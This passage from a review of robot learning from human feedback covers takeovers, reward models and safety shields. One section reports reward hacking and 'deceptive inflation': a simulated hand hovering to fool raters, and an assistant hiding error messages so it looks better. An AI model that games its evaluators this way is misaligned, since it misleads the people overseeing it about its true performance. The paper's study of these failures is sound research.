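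The alarm can also trigger a safer manoeuvre. In one test with ε = 0.1, the first drone switched to following a recorded safe flight whenever its plan entered the suspect region. Its collision rate fell from 52% to 14%. In another test, a researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for reasons such as the drone passing too close above a table. The researchers then flew a physical drone 30 times with the corrected software. The drone flew higher over the table and no longer went through a ladder.

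All the human stops in these tests came from researchers, but the method can accommodate lay people's differing standards. It can build a separate alarm from each person's stops and check whether that alarm also catches the states other people flagged. If it misses some, the robot can obey all the alarms. A household robot could then respect a nervous grandparent's limits without averaging them with a bolder teenager's.

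### Learning from drivers who take over

A takeover signals that something was wrong and also shows the robot an alternative. Driving provides the most data, because cars with automated driving record what happens when the person behind the wheel intervenes. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chinese cities. The people who took over were ordinary drivers or safety testers. Even the ordinary drivers had passed a driving test, so they were more experienced at the task than someone using a robot arm for the first time.

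The simplest approach is to train the car to copy what it recorded. But drivers sometimes intervene when the car's plan is fine, and sometimes they intervene too late.

Ren and colleagues therefore created versions of each correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also generated variations on the car's own plans, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A scoring model trained on good driving and on the moments before takeovers ranked the candidates. The researchers changed the training example only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if a candidate scored clearly higher than the recorded path.

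| Training method | Reconstructed scenes completed without failure |
|---|---|
| No further training | 70.9% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.3% |
| Using earlier or alternative paths | 81.6% |

The test used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, with automated checks for collisions. Copying improved the overall result but made the car slightly worse when other vehicles cut in (84.9% against 86.9%) and when it had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic. The earlier corrections worked better with a wider range of shifts. The success rate was about 76% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and over 81% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react, so results in real traffic might differ.

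For the tea arm, moving a takeover from 2.8 to 1.3 seconds would put the correction before the turn towards the person. This method needs no extra answers from supervisors, unlike that of Zhu and colleagues, which asks them how late they were. But it can only shift takeovers that happened, so it does nothing if nobody reacts to the 2 cm pass.

### Why people take over from a robot arm

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people mostly take over from a robot arm because it is not making progress. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The quality of the arm's latest action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. The difference was that progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed over the steps before an intervention.

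A robot on the fast tea path makes good progress, so someone who watches for stalling has no reason to intervene and steer it toward the slow one. The study's tasks contained no person to endanger, and participants were looking out for lack of success, so it doesn't show that people would ignore a danger. Progress was also a weak predictor of interventions. When a model based on it forecast one, a person had intervened only 17.5% of the time.

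People's corrections were also far from ideal. The researchers estimated that intervention actions led to routes about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the arm ended up further from its goal.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as hints about what to try. Their software adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. If this bonus raised the value of earlier states, as rewards usually do, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that lead to a takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, a state ten steps before the takeover would gain about 0.3 in value. An arm serving tea might learn to swing towards a person's shoulder because a takeover usually follows. To prevent this, the software keeps a separate estimate of future value that leaves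 out the bonus.

The method outperformed a standard method using human corrections in two tasks on physical robots. A two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts with the new method and in none with the standard one. When the task was pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% with the new method and 30% with the standard one. The researchers measured task success but did not count knocks or excessive force.

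### Experts and novices at the controls

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, provide a rare comparison of expert and novice corrections on physical robots. In an ordinary takeover, the person has full control. Their method instead combines the two sets of commands:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

In this formula, α is the robot's share of control. It falls when the person pushes hard, when the two commands disagree, or when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. Someone who pushes firmly against the tea arm's movement would therefore get nearly full control within a few time steps. A separate stop button would still be wise for emergencies.

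Two of the researchers first corrected a robot arm as it put a can in a cupboard and scooped almonds into a bag. Policies trained on their blended corrections had success rates at least 30 percentage points higher than policies trained on full takeovers. Any spill counted as a failure in the almond task, so its success rate partly reflected careful handling.

Fourteen novices then corrected the same robot. Blending was again better than full takeovers in three of four conditions, but with either method, the robot improved less than it had with the experts. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because the novices used a different controller and the researchers did not put the novices' corrections through the same repeated rounds of training. Still, developers should not assume that results from a laboratory's own staff will carry over to customers.

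*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) also avoids abrupt takeovers, which can jolt a robot when it is pressing against something. A person pushes on a handle attached to the arm while the robot keeps moving. They can feel the robot's intended motion, and the software records how hard they push. A lay person who wants the robot to leave more room for their shoulder could use such a handle without learning any controls.

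People can correct a robot before it finishes a movement if they see a reason to. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) analyses 3,585 corrections from 120 members of a university community, whose first corrections came at every stage of the robot's movement. However, the participants believed that successful trials would earn them a bonus, so they had an incentive to correct failures and inefficiency. The study therefore does not show that danger prompts people to intervene early.

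### Repairing a robot with a written rule

People can also correct a robot after it fails by telling it what to do differently. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong* (2022), van Waveren, Pek and colleagues asked 28 people online, most with little or no programming experience, to correct a simulated kitchen robot. For each of three failures, the participants explained what had gone wrong and wrote a rule to prevent it.

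| Task | Failure | Correct repair | Understood the failure | Wrote a working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a salad | No tomato slices left | Chop a whole tomato | 79% | 71% |
| Bake a cake | No wheat flour left | Use almond flour | 71% | 61% |
| Deliver coffee | Robot got stuck on a carpet | Keep off carpets | 82% | 61% |

Most people could write a correct rule in ordinary language, but even they struggled to build the same rule from visual programming blocks. The researchers turned correct rules into shields that replaced or ruled out actions, then retrained the robot. It learned to deliver the coffee in about 24 attempts with the carpet rule, but kept getting stuck without it.

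The carpet rule is the closest of the three to a safety limit. In one wrong answer, someone told the robot to move one tile down, one right and one up. This worked in the kitchen on the screen, and the robot learned it even faster than the correct rule, but in a different kitchen it might lead the robot away from its goal. A rule for the tea arm such as "go round the left of the chair" would fail in the same way if someone moved the chair, but "keep hot drinks 30 cm from people" would still apply.

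van Waveren and colleagues found that correct answers resembled one another more than they resembled wrong ones, which might help software filter out mistakes. A simple comparison of wording grouped 52 of the 55 correct answers together, but it put 11 of the 29 wrong answers with them. A manufacturer would need a better check before letting such rules control a hot drink.

The robot asked for help only when it detected that it had failed. An empty shelf and a carpet that traps the robot are obvious failures, but the tea arm still completes its delivery after the close pass, so the robot would never ask about it. If it did ask, the people in the study might well write a good rule.

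### Late stops, missed stops and places the robot never goes

Human reaction time limits what a stop button can do. An arm moving at 40 cm per second covers 20 cm during a half-second reaction, and gentle braking adds another 8 cm. The person must decide to press the button while the cup is at least 28 cm away. That is only slightly closer than the cup's nearest point on the slow path. The supervisors in Saunders and colleagues' study averaged 0.8 seconds per observation, and a reaction that long would increase the distance to 40 cm.

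Late stops also teach the wrong boundary. If people press the button when the cup is 5 cm from a shoulder, an alarm trained on those stops may sound only at about 5 cm, too late for the arm to brake in time. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several time steps before the failure as unsafe. For the tea arm, a developer could calculate the number of steps from the arm's speed and how quickly it can brake.

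A missed stop can mislead the robot more than a late one, because Poletti and colleagues' software treats the absence of a stop as evidence of safety. Suppose the software applies the formula at every step, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, and compares one unit of danger at the shoulder with none. By that formula, an attentive supervisor would let the arm reach a dangerous shoulder without a stop only 0.7% of the time. A single unstopped approach therefore multiplies the software's odds that the shoulder is safe by about 150, even if the supervisor was looking at their phone. If the software allowed for a 10% chance that a person misses an entire approach, the odds would rise only about ninefold.

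*From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a study of learning to drive with human help, notes that continuous oversight demands a lot of operators. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of this work to a software agent, which learns when to intervene, how to correct the robot and when to return control. A person stays on as a backup. This saves effort, but someone who rarely has to act may be slow to notice when the agent misses something.

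A supervisor who never misses anything creates a different problem, because a tea arm that is always stopped at 30 cm gathers no experience of what to do at 10 cm. It may behave unpredictably the first time nobody stops it. The family also can't tell which stops were necessary, since the arm might have turned away by itself.

Keeping a robot away from places where it has crashed can also lead it to crash elsewhere. When Feldman and colleagues made a drone's planner avoid the region around its recorded crashes at all times, 32% of flights still ended in a collision, with crashes now concentrated at the corners of obstacles. The recorded stops did not cover these corners because the old planner had rarely crashed there.

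A developer can fill some of these gaps by putting a dummy in the chair and cold water in the cup. The arm can then continue past the point where a person would have stopped it, while sensors record how close it comes to the dummy. People can watch the same trips and press a button when they would have stopped the arm, without actually halting it. This would show how many of the close passes they notice and how early.

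## Robots and reward models that mistake looking successful for being safe

A robot that learns from ratings repeats whatever earned high marks, so a rare movement that someone rated too highly can become common. This can happen even when the mistake hardly changes the robot's average rating, for example when people overrate one close pass in a hundred.

Suppose raters watch the tea arm from the side, cannot see the gap between cup and shoulder, and give the fast path 1.0 and the slow path 0.8. To begin with, the arm takes the fast path on one trip in 100. After each round of ratings, the software updates the probability of each path:

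new probability ∝ old probability × exp(5 × rating)

The odds that the arm takes the fast path grow by a factor of exp(5 × 0.2), about 2.7, each round. After five rounds it takes that path on 60% of trips, and after ten, on 99.6%. The raters are no more careless than before, but their mistake now affects almost every trip.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example from 2017, when Christiano, Amodei and colleagues were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The reward came from a person's choices between pairs of short clips.

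All the clips showed the scene from one angle. The robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be holding the object, but never learned to pick it up. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

Training produced this behavior without any plan to fool anyone. An untrained hand moves at random, so it sometimes drifts in front of the object. A person who mistakes this for a grasp prefers that clip, and training then makes the movement more frequent. Among all the movements that look like a grasp, the hand tends to settle on hovering because it is much easier to find than grasping.

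The researchers could fix the reward because they found out what the hand was doing. That is fairly easy in a simulator, where anyone can move the camera or read the object's position. A family at home may only ever watch their tea-serving robot arm from the sofa, so they may not notice if its path looks good from there but is unsafe.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a system learns from raters with an incomplete view. They start from the usual model of a preference comparison, in which the probability that a rater prefers rollout A to rollout B is

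P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

Here G is the return of a rollout, and β describes how reliably the rater picks the better of two rollouts. If the rater sees everything, enough comparisons reveal every difference in return, and therefore the best policy.

A rater with a partial view has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater assigns probabilities to the things that might have happened and judges the video by the average return, weighted by those probabilities. This average is the rollout's *apparent return*. Software built on the assumption that the rater saw everything will learn the apparent return and train the robot to maximise it.

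For the tea arm, suppose a rater values a wide gap 7 points above a narrow one, and a quick delivery 1 point above a slow one. The slow path is worth 10 and the fast path 4. From the side, the rater can't see the gap and believes with probability q that it is wide, whichever path the arm takes. A third option is to take the slow path but stop halfway and swing round so the camera can see the gap. The tea arrives late and lukewarm, so this trip is worth only 7, but the rater can see exactly what happened.

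| Trip | True return | Apparent return, trusting rater (q = 0.8) | Apparent return, sceptical rater (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path, 30 cm gap | 10 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Fast path, 2 cm gap | 4 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| Slow path with a stop to show the gap | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The plain slow path is the best of the three, but the fast path appears 1 point better at any value of q. The trusting rater teaches the arm to pass at 2 cm, while the sceptical rater teaches it to waste time proving that it is safe. The trusting rater would teach the slow path only if they were over 94% sure that the gap was wide on slow trips while staying 80% sure on fast ones.

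Lang and colleagues call the trusting rater's result *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the truly best policy, the robot's policy looks better to the rater and makes the rater overestimate it more. They call the sceptical rater's result *overjustification*, where the robot reduces the rater's underestimate but achieves a lower true return. The definition of deception they adopt covers any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it is intended.

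They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on appearances leads to the wrong policy. The core of the argument is short. For any policy, on average,

apparent return − true return = overestimate − underestimate

A robot that switches from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises its apparent return and lowers its true return. The difference between apparent and true return therefore rises, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that the software has unlimited comparisons, and that the truly best policy is not also one of the best-looking ones.

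The paper's own examples concern a software assistant that hides error messages or fills a log with needless detail. Training the assistant on comparisons from a simulated rater changed its behaviour in almost exactly the cases the theory predicted.

The problem disappears if the rater already knows the robot's policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Nobody reasons perfectly, but a rater who knows that this arm usually passes with 2 cm of clearance can rate a trip lower without seeing the gap. A manufacturer that measures clearance could give raters the figures before they start.

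Even with a perfect view, raters can misjudge risk. *RLHS* (2025) argues that learning from feedback goes wrong whenever raters are very uncertain, including about what will happen next. For example, someone can see a 2 cm gap clearly and still misjudge how often a gap that small would lead to a scald.

### Why software cannot simply correct for the view

If developers know what the rater can see, they could design the software to account for it. Lang and colleagues show that this works only in some cases. In their four test cases, software given the simulated rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, while ordinary software never did. In the fourth case, the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

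The tea arm has the same difficulty. Suppose the software knows that the trusting rater gives an 80% probability to a wide gap, and works out from the feedback that a slow trip seen from the side is worth 8.6 to them. It can then infer only that

0.8 × (value of a wide gap) + 0.2 × (value of a narrow gap) = 8.6

Values of 10 and 3 fit this equation, and so do 8 and 11. The software cannot rule out that the rater likes near-misses unless some ratings come from a view in which wide and narrow gaps look different.

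Knowing a person's beliefs exactly is also unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) loosens this requirement by describing a belief as a list of features, such as how fast or careful a movement seems, each with a strength. The software's model of the rater then only has to be flexible enough to represent everything the true model could. That would make the correction more practical, but it can't recover a preference about the gap from raters whose answers never depend on the gap.

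### Reward models that stand in for people

Robot developers increasingly use general-purpose reward models, which score a video of any task from a written instruction, to reduce the need for human ratings. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how well three such models agree with people:

- ReWiND learns from expert demonstrations and from altered versions of them that stand in for failures.
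- GVL asks a general AI model, in this case GPT-5, to score individual frames.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with extra training to estimate a robot's progress.

The videos and human scores came from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at many sites. An evaluator thinks up a task, and the system runs several policies on it with the same robot and a similar starting position, without revealing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 to 100 and, for a representative pair, also says which was better and why.

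Tian and colleagues do not describe the evaluators' backgrounds. The evaluators set tasks at sites equipped with a robot arm, so many are probably roboticists. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how lay raters would score robots.

The test covered 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. For every pair of rollouts that the evaluator had scored differently, Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked the same one higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

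| Type of task | Number of tasks | Agreement with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 427 | 72–77% |
| Turning objects to a new position | 68 | Low to mid 60s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 60s |
| Using a tool | 47 | 52–62% |

The ranges cover the three models. On tool use, the worst of them was barely better than a coin toss.

In a video from the researchers' laboratory, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward. In another video, two of the models kept raising the reward while a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it.

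The error comes partly from how these models are trained. In ReWiND, the training target for each frame of a successful demonstration is the fraction of the video that has passed. If the fast tea path were among the demonstrations, the frame at its closest point, 3 seconds into a 5-second trip, would get a target of 0.6 whether the gap was 2 cm or 30 cm. A common test of reward models has a similar weakness, because it checks only whether the predicted reward rises steadily through a successful video.

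Telling the model to look out for danger did not solve the problem. The researchers' prompt described GPT-5 as a "safety-aware evaluator" and asked for low scores when the robot approached unsafe behaviour. But it also presented the frames in random order and told the model to judge them one at a time. If the model follows that instruction, its scores can reflect how narrow a gap is but not how quickly it is closing.

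A reward model's errors can affect a robot even if the robot never trains on them. Some systems generate several possible movements and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one candidate in 100 is dangerous, on average, and the reward model scores dangerous candidates above all the safe ones. With 50 candidates per decision, the robot will choose a dangerous movement about 40% of the time.

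### What the human scores add

These results favour asking people, because the human evaluators penalised unsafe contact, clumsy execution and shortcuts that the models rewarded. Lay raters could probably provide much of this information too, since seeing a lid hit a bowl or nuts land on the table takes no training in robotics. A developer who replaces human raters with a reward model that only tracks progress may lose this safety information.

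Tian and colleagues consider the objection that reward models fail because they lack information about force, touch and sound. They reply that people judged the same behaviour accurately without that information. But the study defines an accurate judgement as one that agrees with the human score. If a reward model had given a low score to a 2 cm pass that the evaluator overlooked, the study would have counted that score as an error. The comparison therefore can't identify what the people missed, though it does show that they notice visible errors the models miss.

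### Showing reward models what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues blame the models' optimism mainly on a shortage of examples of failure. Failed attempts take time and can break equipment, and researchers usually remove them from the data before teaching a robot by imitation. Tian and colleagues tested whether examples would help by adding three kinds to GPT-5's instructions.

Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up objects, where the failures were easy to see. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed an example of how the reward should change from moment to moment during a bad attempt, which raised accuracy by about 10%.

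RoboArena has no moment-by-moment scores, so the researchers had GPT-5 score a pair of rollouts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. They then used the scores for the worse rollout as the bad example. One human judgement about a whole attempt can therefore help to locate a mistake within it, but only if the person prefers the right attempt. If a rater preferred the fast path in the tea videos, the software would keep scores that favour it and present the slow path as the bad example.

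In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used failures on a much larger scale. They trained a reward model, also called Robometer, on over a million recordings of robots and people, many of which show failed attempts. The model learns to estimate progress in successful recordings and to predict which of two recordings better completes the task. The comparisons need no new human labels, because software pairs a success with a failure, a recording of the correct task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards.

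Liang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A version that learned only from progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

Better rewards also improved robots' performance. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer, an arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%. With another reward model, RoboReward, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Liang and colleagues say that the arm trained with Robometer learned to avoid collisions, but they measured success and did not count collisions separately.

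The closest thing to a safety test used 100 recordings of a robot arm, 70 of which showed failures. Half the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the rest the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Robometer detected failures better than four alternatives, averaging 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. This could help an arm carrying tea recognise that it has spilled, but the test had no category for a successful trip that nearly hurt someone.

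Robometer's training would not supply that category either. Both tea paths end in a delivery, so pairing successes with failures never compares them with each other. Training also uses only eight frames of each recording. In a 5-second trip, those frames are about 0.7 seconds apart. If the cup approaches and leaves at 40 cm per second, it is within 10 cm of the shoulder for 0.4 seconds, so the whole near-miss can fall between two frames.

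Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no direct information about contact forces or how firm a grip is, and that they did not train it to recognise safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate safety output trained on safety labels. A developer would then have to decide whether those labels come from lay raters, experts or sensors.

### Loopholes that need no human rater

Robots also exploit rewards that come from a formula instead of a person. *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated robot to find the place shown in a photograph, using an existing formula that rewarded it for turning towards the target once it was close enough. The robot learned to collect this reward repeatedly by entering the target area, turning to face the target, leaving, turning away and coming back, without ever ending the attempt.

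This resembles the loops that excess praise creates, but a designer's formula caused it. Yadav and colleagues fixed it by making the robot lose as much reward when it left the area as it had gained by entering. They defined an angle that equals the robot's angle to the target inside the area and 180 degrees outside it, and rewarded only reductions in that angle. A robot that enters and turns to face the target gains 180 degrees' worth of reward, then loses all of it when it leaves.

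Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loophole because it appears only after enough training. The same could happen with lay ratings. A tea arm might behave well in a short trial because it has not yet practised enough to find the path that best exploits its raters.

Other loopholes come from what a designer takes for granted. Dharna and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored 20% higher on average than human players. They also describe a simulated humanoid meant to discover different ways of walking. After its designers removed the rule that ended an attempt when its body dropped too low, the humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Nobody had thought to forbid this because the old rule had prevented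 it.

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate videos of a robot carrying out an instruction, which developers can use to plan or practise movements. Two general-purpose video raters, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, provided the rewards. Some videos earned high scores by hiding physical defects behind blur, shadow or an object in the way, which is a closer parallel to the hovering hand. Other high-scoring videos showed little movement, simplified the background or broke the laws of physics.

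| System | Where the reward came from | What earned it | Did people rate the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand | People's choices between clips | Hovering in front of the object | Yes |
| Robot video models | Automatic video raters | Hidden defects, little movement | No, but VideoAlign had learned from human preferences |
| Image navigation | A formula | Leaving and re-entering the target area | No |
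| Racing boat | The game's score | Circling and crashing | No |
| Simulated humanoid | A search for new ways to walk | Sliding on its hips | No |

Only the hand exploited people's judgement directly. In the other cases, the loopholes were in measured rewards, so replacing raters with a formula would not by itself make the tea arm safe.

### No reward for what nobody can see

To stop the videos from hiding their faults, Li and colleagues built an evaluator that first describes what is visible without knowing the instruction, so that it is less likely to mistake the intended result for the actual one. It then checks the instruction's requirements one by one, looks again at doubtful frames and calculates

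score = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

T stands for task completion, P for physical plausibility and V for picture quality, each scored up to 1. In one video, the robot was supposed to pick up a green cube but never visibly grasped it. The formula still gave 0.28 because the motion was plausible and the picture fairly clear. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the robot failed or if an essential part of the task can't be verified.

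Both general-purpose raters gave a positive reward to all 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. With the final rule, the new evaluator rewarded none of them when it ran on one AI model and three when it ran on another. Without the rule, it rewarded 48 and 51. Software had labelled the clips, and Li and colleagues had used them while designing the evaluator, so it might do less well on new videos.

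A similar rule for the tea arm would withhold the reward whenever the gap is out of sight. The arm would then get no reward for the hidden 2 cm pass. But with only the side camera, it would get none for the plain slow path either, so it would learn to stop and show the gap. This is overjustification again. The stop would leave the tea lukewarm, though that is a much smaller problem than a scald. A second camera would make the stop unnecessary.

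### How often raters need the better view

Rating every trip from two angles takes more work, and it may not be necessary. Lang and colleagues mention the option of mixing a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones. Suppose a share f of the tea ratings come from people with an overhead view, who give each path its true value, and the reward model learns the average. The slow path then beats the fast one if

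10f + (1 − f)(3 + 7q) > 4f + (1 − f)(4 + 7q)

This simplifies to 6f > 1 − f, so more than one rating in seven has to come from above, for any value of q. If the raters at the side are sceptical, about 39% of ratings have to come from above for the plain slow path to look better than stopping to show the gap.

The calculation assumes that the arm behaves the same on every trip. If the arm's inputs reveal when the overhead camera is on, it can learn to take the slow path on those trips and the fast path on the rest. The calculation also assumes that raters with a clear view will object to a near-miss that ended well, but many people do not.

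Extra camera views help an automatic judge only if it has learned what to look for. Dopamine receives a picture of the completed task and video from three synchronised cameras, yet it agreed with people on at most 62% of the tool-use pairs. Tian and colleagues did not test it with fewer cameras, so their results don't show how much the extra views helped.

### Asking about trips that have not happened

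All these remedies apply only after the robot has done something wrong. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for finding the reward model's mistakes before the robot acts on them. ReQueST first learns to predict how the world responds to the robot's actions. It then generates hypothetical trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

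The software chooses each invented trajectory by maximising

J(trajectory) + λ × log p(trajectory)

where p measures how realistic the trajectory is, λ sets how much realism matters, and J is one of four goals. One seeks behaviour that the reward model scores as highly as possible. If the model has a loophole, this search is likely to find it, and the person can label it before any robot tries it. The other goals seek behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, behaviour that several copies of the reward model disagree about, and behaviour unlike anything in the existing data.

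Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. During training the agent started near the goal and rarely came across the trap, but in the test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

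For the tea arm, the software would search possible deliveries for the one its reward model scores highest. If the raters have been rewarding speed, this might be a 4-second trip that brushes the person's sleeve. Showing the raters this delivery would reveal what they had been teaching, without involving a real person or real tea.

These experiments used simulated raters that labelled each step from the true rules of the task. A real rater who sees an invented trip from the side might approve it, and the loophole would then look like a confirmed preference. But an invented trip has no fixed camera, so if the simulator represents the person's position, the software can also show the trip from above, in slow motion and with the gap to the person marked.

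Reddy and colleagues found that unrealistic trajectories were useful in the navigation task, where a position is easy to judge, but that strictly realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game, where strange images would be hard for a person to interpret. The arm's software also has to learn how the world behaves. Reddy and colleagues used random movements for this, which would be unsafe with hot tea near a person, but they suggest that safe demonstrations and records of past failures could be used instead.

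## Why rare accidents need measured limits as well as ratings

If a robot arm scalded someone on one in every 1,000 trips with a cup of tea, a household that drinks ten cups a day would have three or four scalds a year. Yet someone who watched 300 trips would have a 74% chance of seeing no scalds. Even an attentive, well-placed rater who was strict about near-misses could have nothing to report.

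### How many clean trips it takes

If accidents happen independently with probability p per trip, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest accident rate that still fits a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Thirty trips without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below 10%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without an accident, or about 4,700 trips if there is one accident.

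A rater who misses accidents has to watch for longer. People can easily overlook a strained joint or a hairline crack in a cup, though not a scald. If a rater notices 40% of accidents, the recorded accident rate is only 0.4p, and the rater needs 7,500 apparently clean trips. At 8 seconds per trip, that takes nearly 17 hours of unbroken attention.

The calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same. A robot that learns from ratings changes its policy after every round, so strictly speaking the count starts again each time. A thousand households could complete 3,000 trips in less than a day, but if the arm were dangerous, they would find out through injuries to their shoulders.

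### Near-misses and deliberate searches

Logging near-misses can shorten the count, because

accident rate = rate of close passes × share of close passes that cause harm

Suppose sensors log every pass within 10 cm, and one such pass in 50 would scald someone. Sixty trips without a close pass are enough to show that fewer than one trip in 20 includes one, which puts the accident rate below 1 in 1,000. The number of trips needed depends on the figure of one in 50. If it is actually one in five, the same 60 trips show only that the accident rate is below 1 in 100.

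Near-miss logs can help predict an accident only if it starts with something the sensors can record. A cup may slip from a weak grip without first coming within 10 cm of anyone, so a log of close distances might show no near miss. In simulated tabletop tasks, Fan and colleagues found that excessive contact force typically lasted for a single control step and that the safety margin shrank little beforehand, whereas excessive tilt and displaced objects typically persisted for dozens of steps. Near-miss logs should therefore be more informative about distance and tilt than about force.

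Testers can also look for failures by staging rare situations. Suppose the person in the chair leans forward on 1% of trips. A tester could use a dummy that leans forward every time. Thirty trips without a hit would show that the arm hits a leaning person less than 10% of the time, so leaning adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the overall accident rate. Waiting for 30 people to lean forward naturally would take about 3,000 trips. This method assumes the 1% figure is right and the dummy leans as people do. It also covers only leaning, so children and loose rugs need their own tests, and testers can't stage a situation they haven't thought of.

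Difficult situations are also useful for training. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated household robot in scenes with narrow corners, fragile objects placed close together, knives balanced on table edges, live stoves and obstacles that had just gone out of view. A robot trained in plain one-room scenes without these hazards committed nearly three times as many safety violations in the test (5.01 per attempt, compared with 1.85) and completed fewer tasks.

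### How a shield works

Counting accidents measures the danger without reducing it. Many designs therefore use ratings to determine which movements the robot prefers, and a separate mechanism to keep measured danger within a limit. Marta and colleagues, for example, used a mechanism called a shield to enforce a minimum distance based on people's ratings.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how software can compute a shield by working backwards from the accident. The designer lists the unsafe states. The software then adds every state from which the robot's surroundings could force it into a listed state, whatever the robot does next, and repeats this until there are no more to add. In any remaining state, the robot has at least one action that keeps it out of the listed states, and the shield allows only such actions.

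Suppose the arm is moving straight towards someone at 10, 20 or 30 cm per step. At each step, the arm can speed up or slow down by 10 cm per step before it moves, and the person can come 10 cm closer. Contact counts as unsafe if the arm is still moving.

| Pass | States the software adds to the list |
|---|---|
| Start | Contact while the arm is moving |
| 1 | Speed 20 at a distance of 20 cm or less; speed 30 at 30 cm or less |
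| 2 | Speed 30 at 40 or 50 cm |
| 3 | None |

If the arm is 90 cm from the person at top speed and keeps going, it could be 50 cm away at the next step and unable to stop in time. So the shield makes it brake at 90 cm but lets it continue at 100 cm. If the model is right, the moving arm will never touch the person, even during training and even if every rater praises speed.

This guarantee is absolute because the software plans for the worst thing the person could do. Where no action is completely safe, a shield can instead allow an action if the chance of an accident within a set number of steps is below a threshold. The shield calculates that chance by assuming the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the robot may take further risks, because the shield applies the threshold afresh at each step. If it allows a 1% risk at each of 20 steps, the total risk can reach about 18%.

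The article shows the trade-off with a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way round a building. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than it would otherwise have flown. With these looser shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

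Overruling the robot can also make it learn the wrong movement. Suppose the policy chooses to turn towards the person, the shield substitutes a movement straight ahead, and the rater presses plus. The software must credit the movement the rater saw, because crediting the policy's original choice would train the arm to turn towards the person.

### An arm that stops before contact

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a shield for a simulated arm at a workbench. The movements of the person beside it came from a motion-capture recording. The policy chose a new target position five times a second, and the shield checked the arm's path 250 times a second.

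At each check, the shield calculates everywhere the person could reach before the arm could stop. It assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second and that a tracking system measures the person's position to within a fixed error. The arm always has a stopping movement that the shield has already verified, and it carries out that movement if the shield cannot verify the next stretch of the path.

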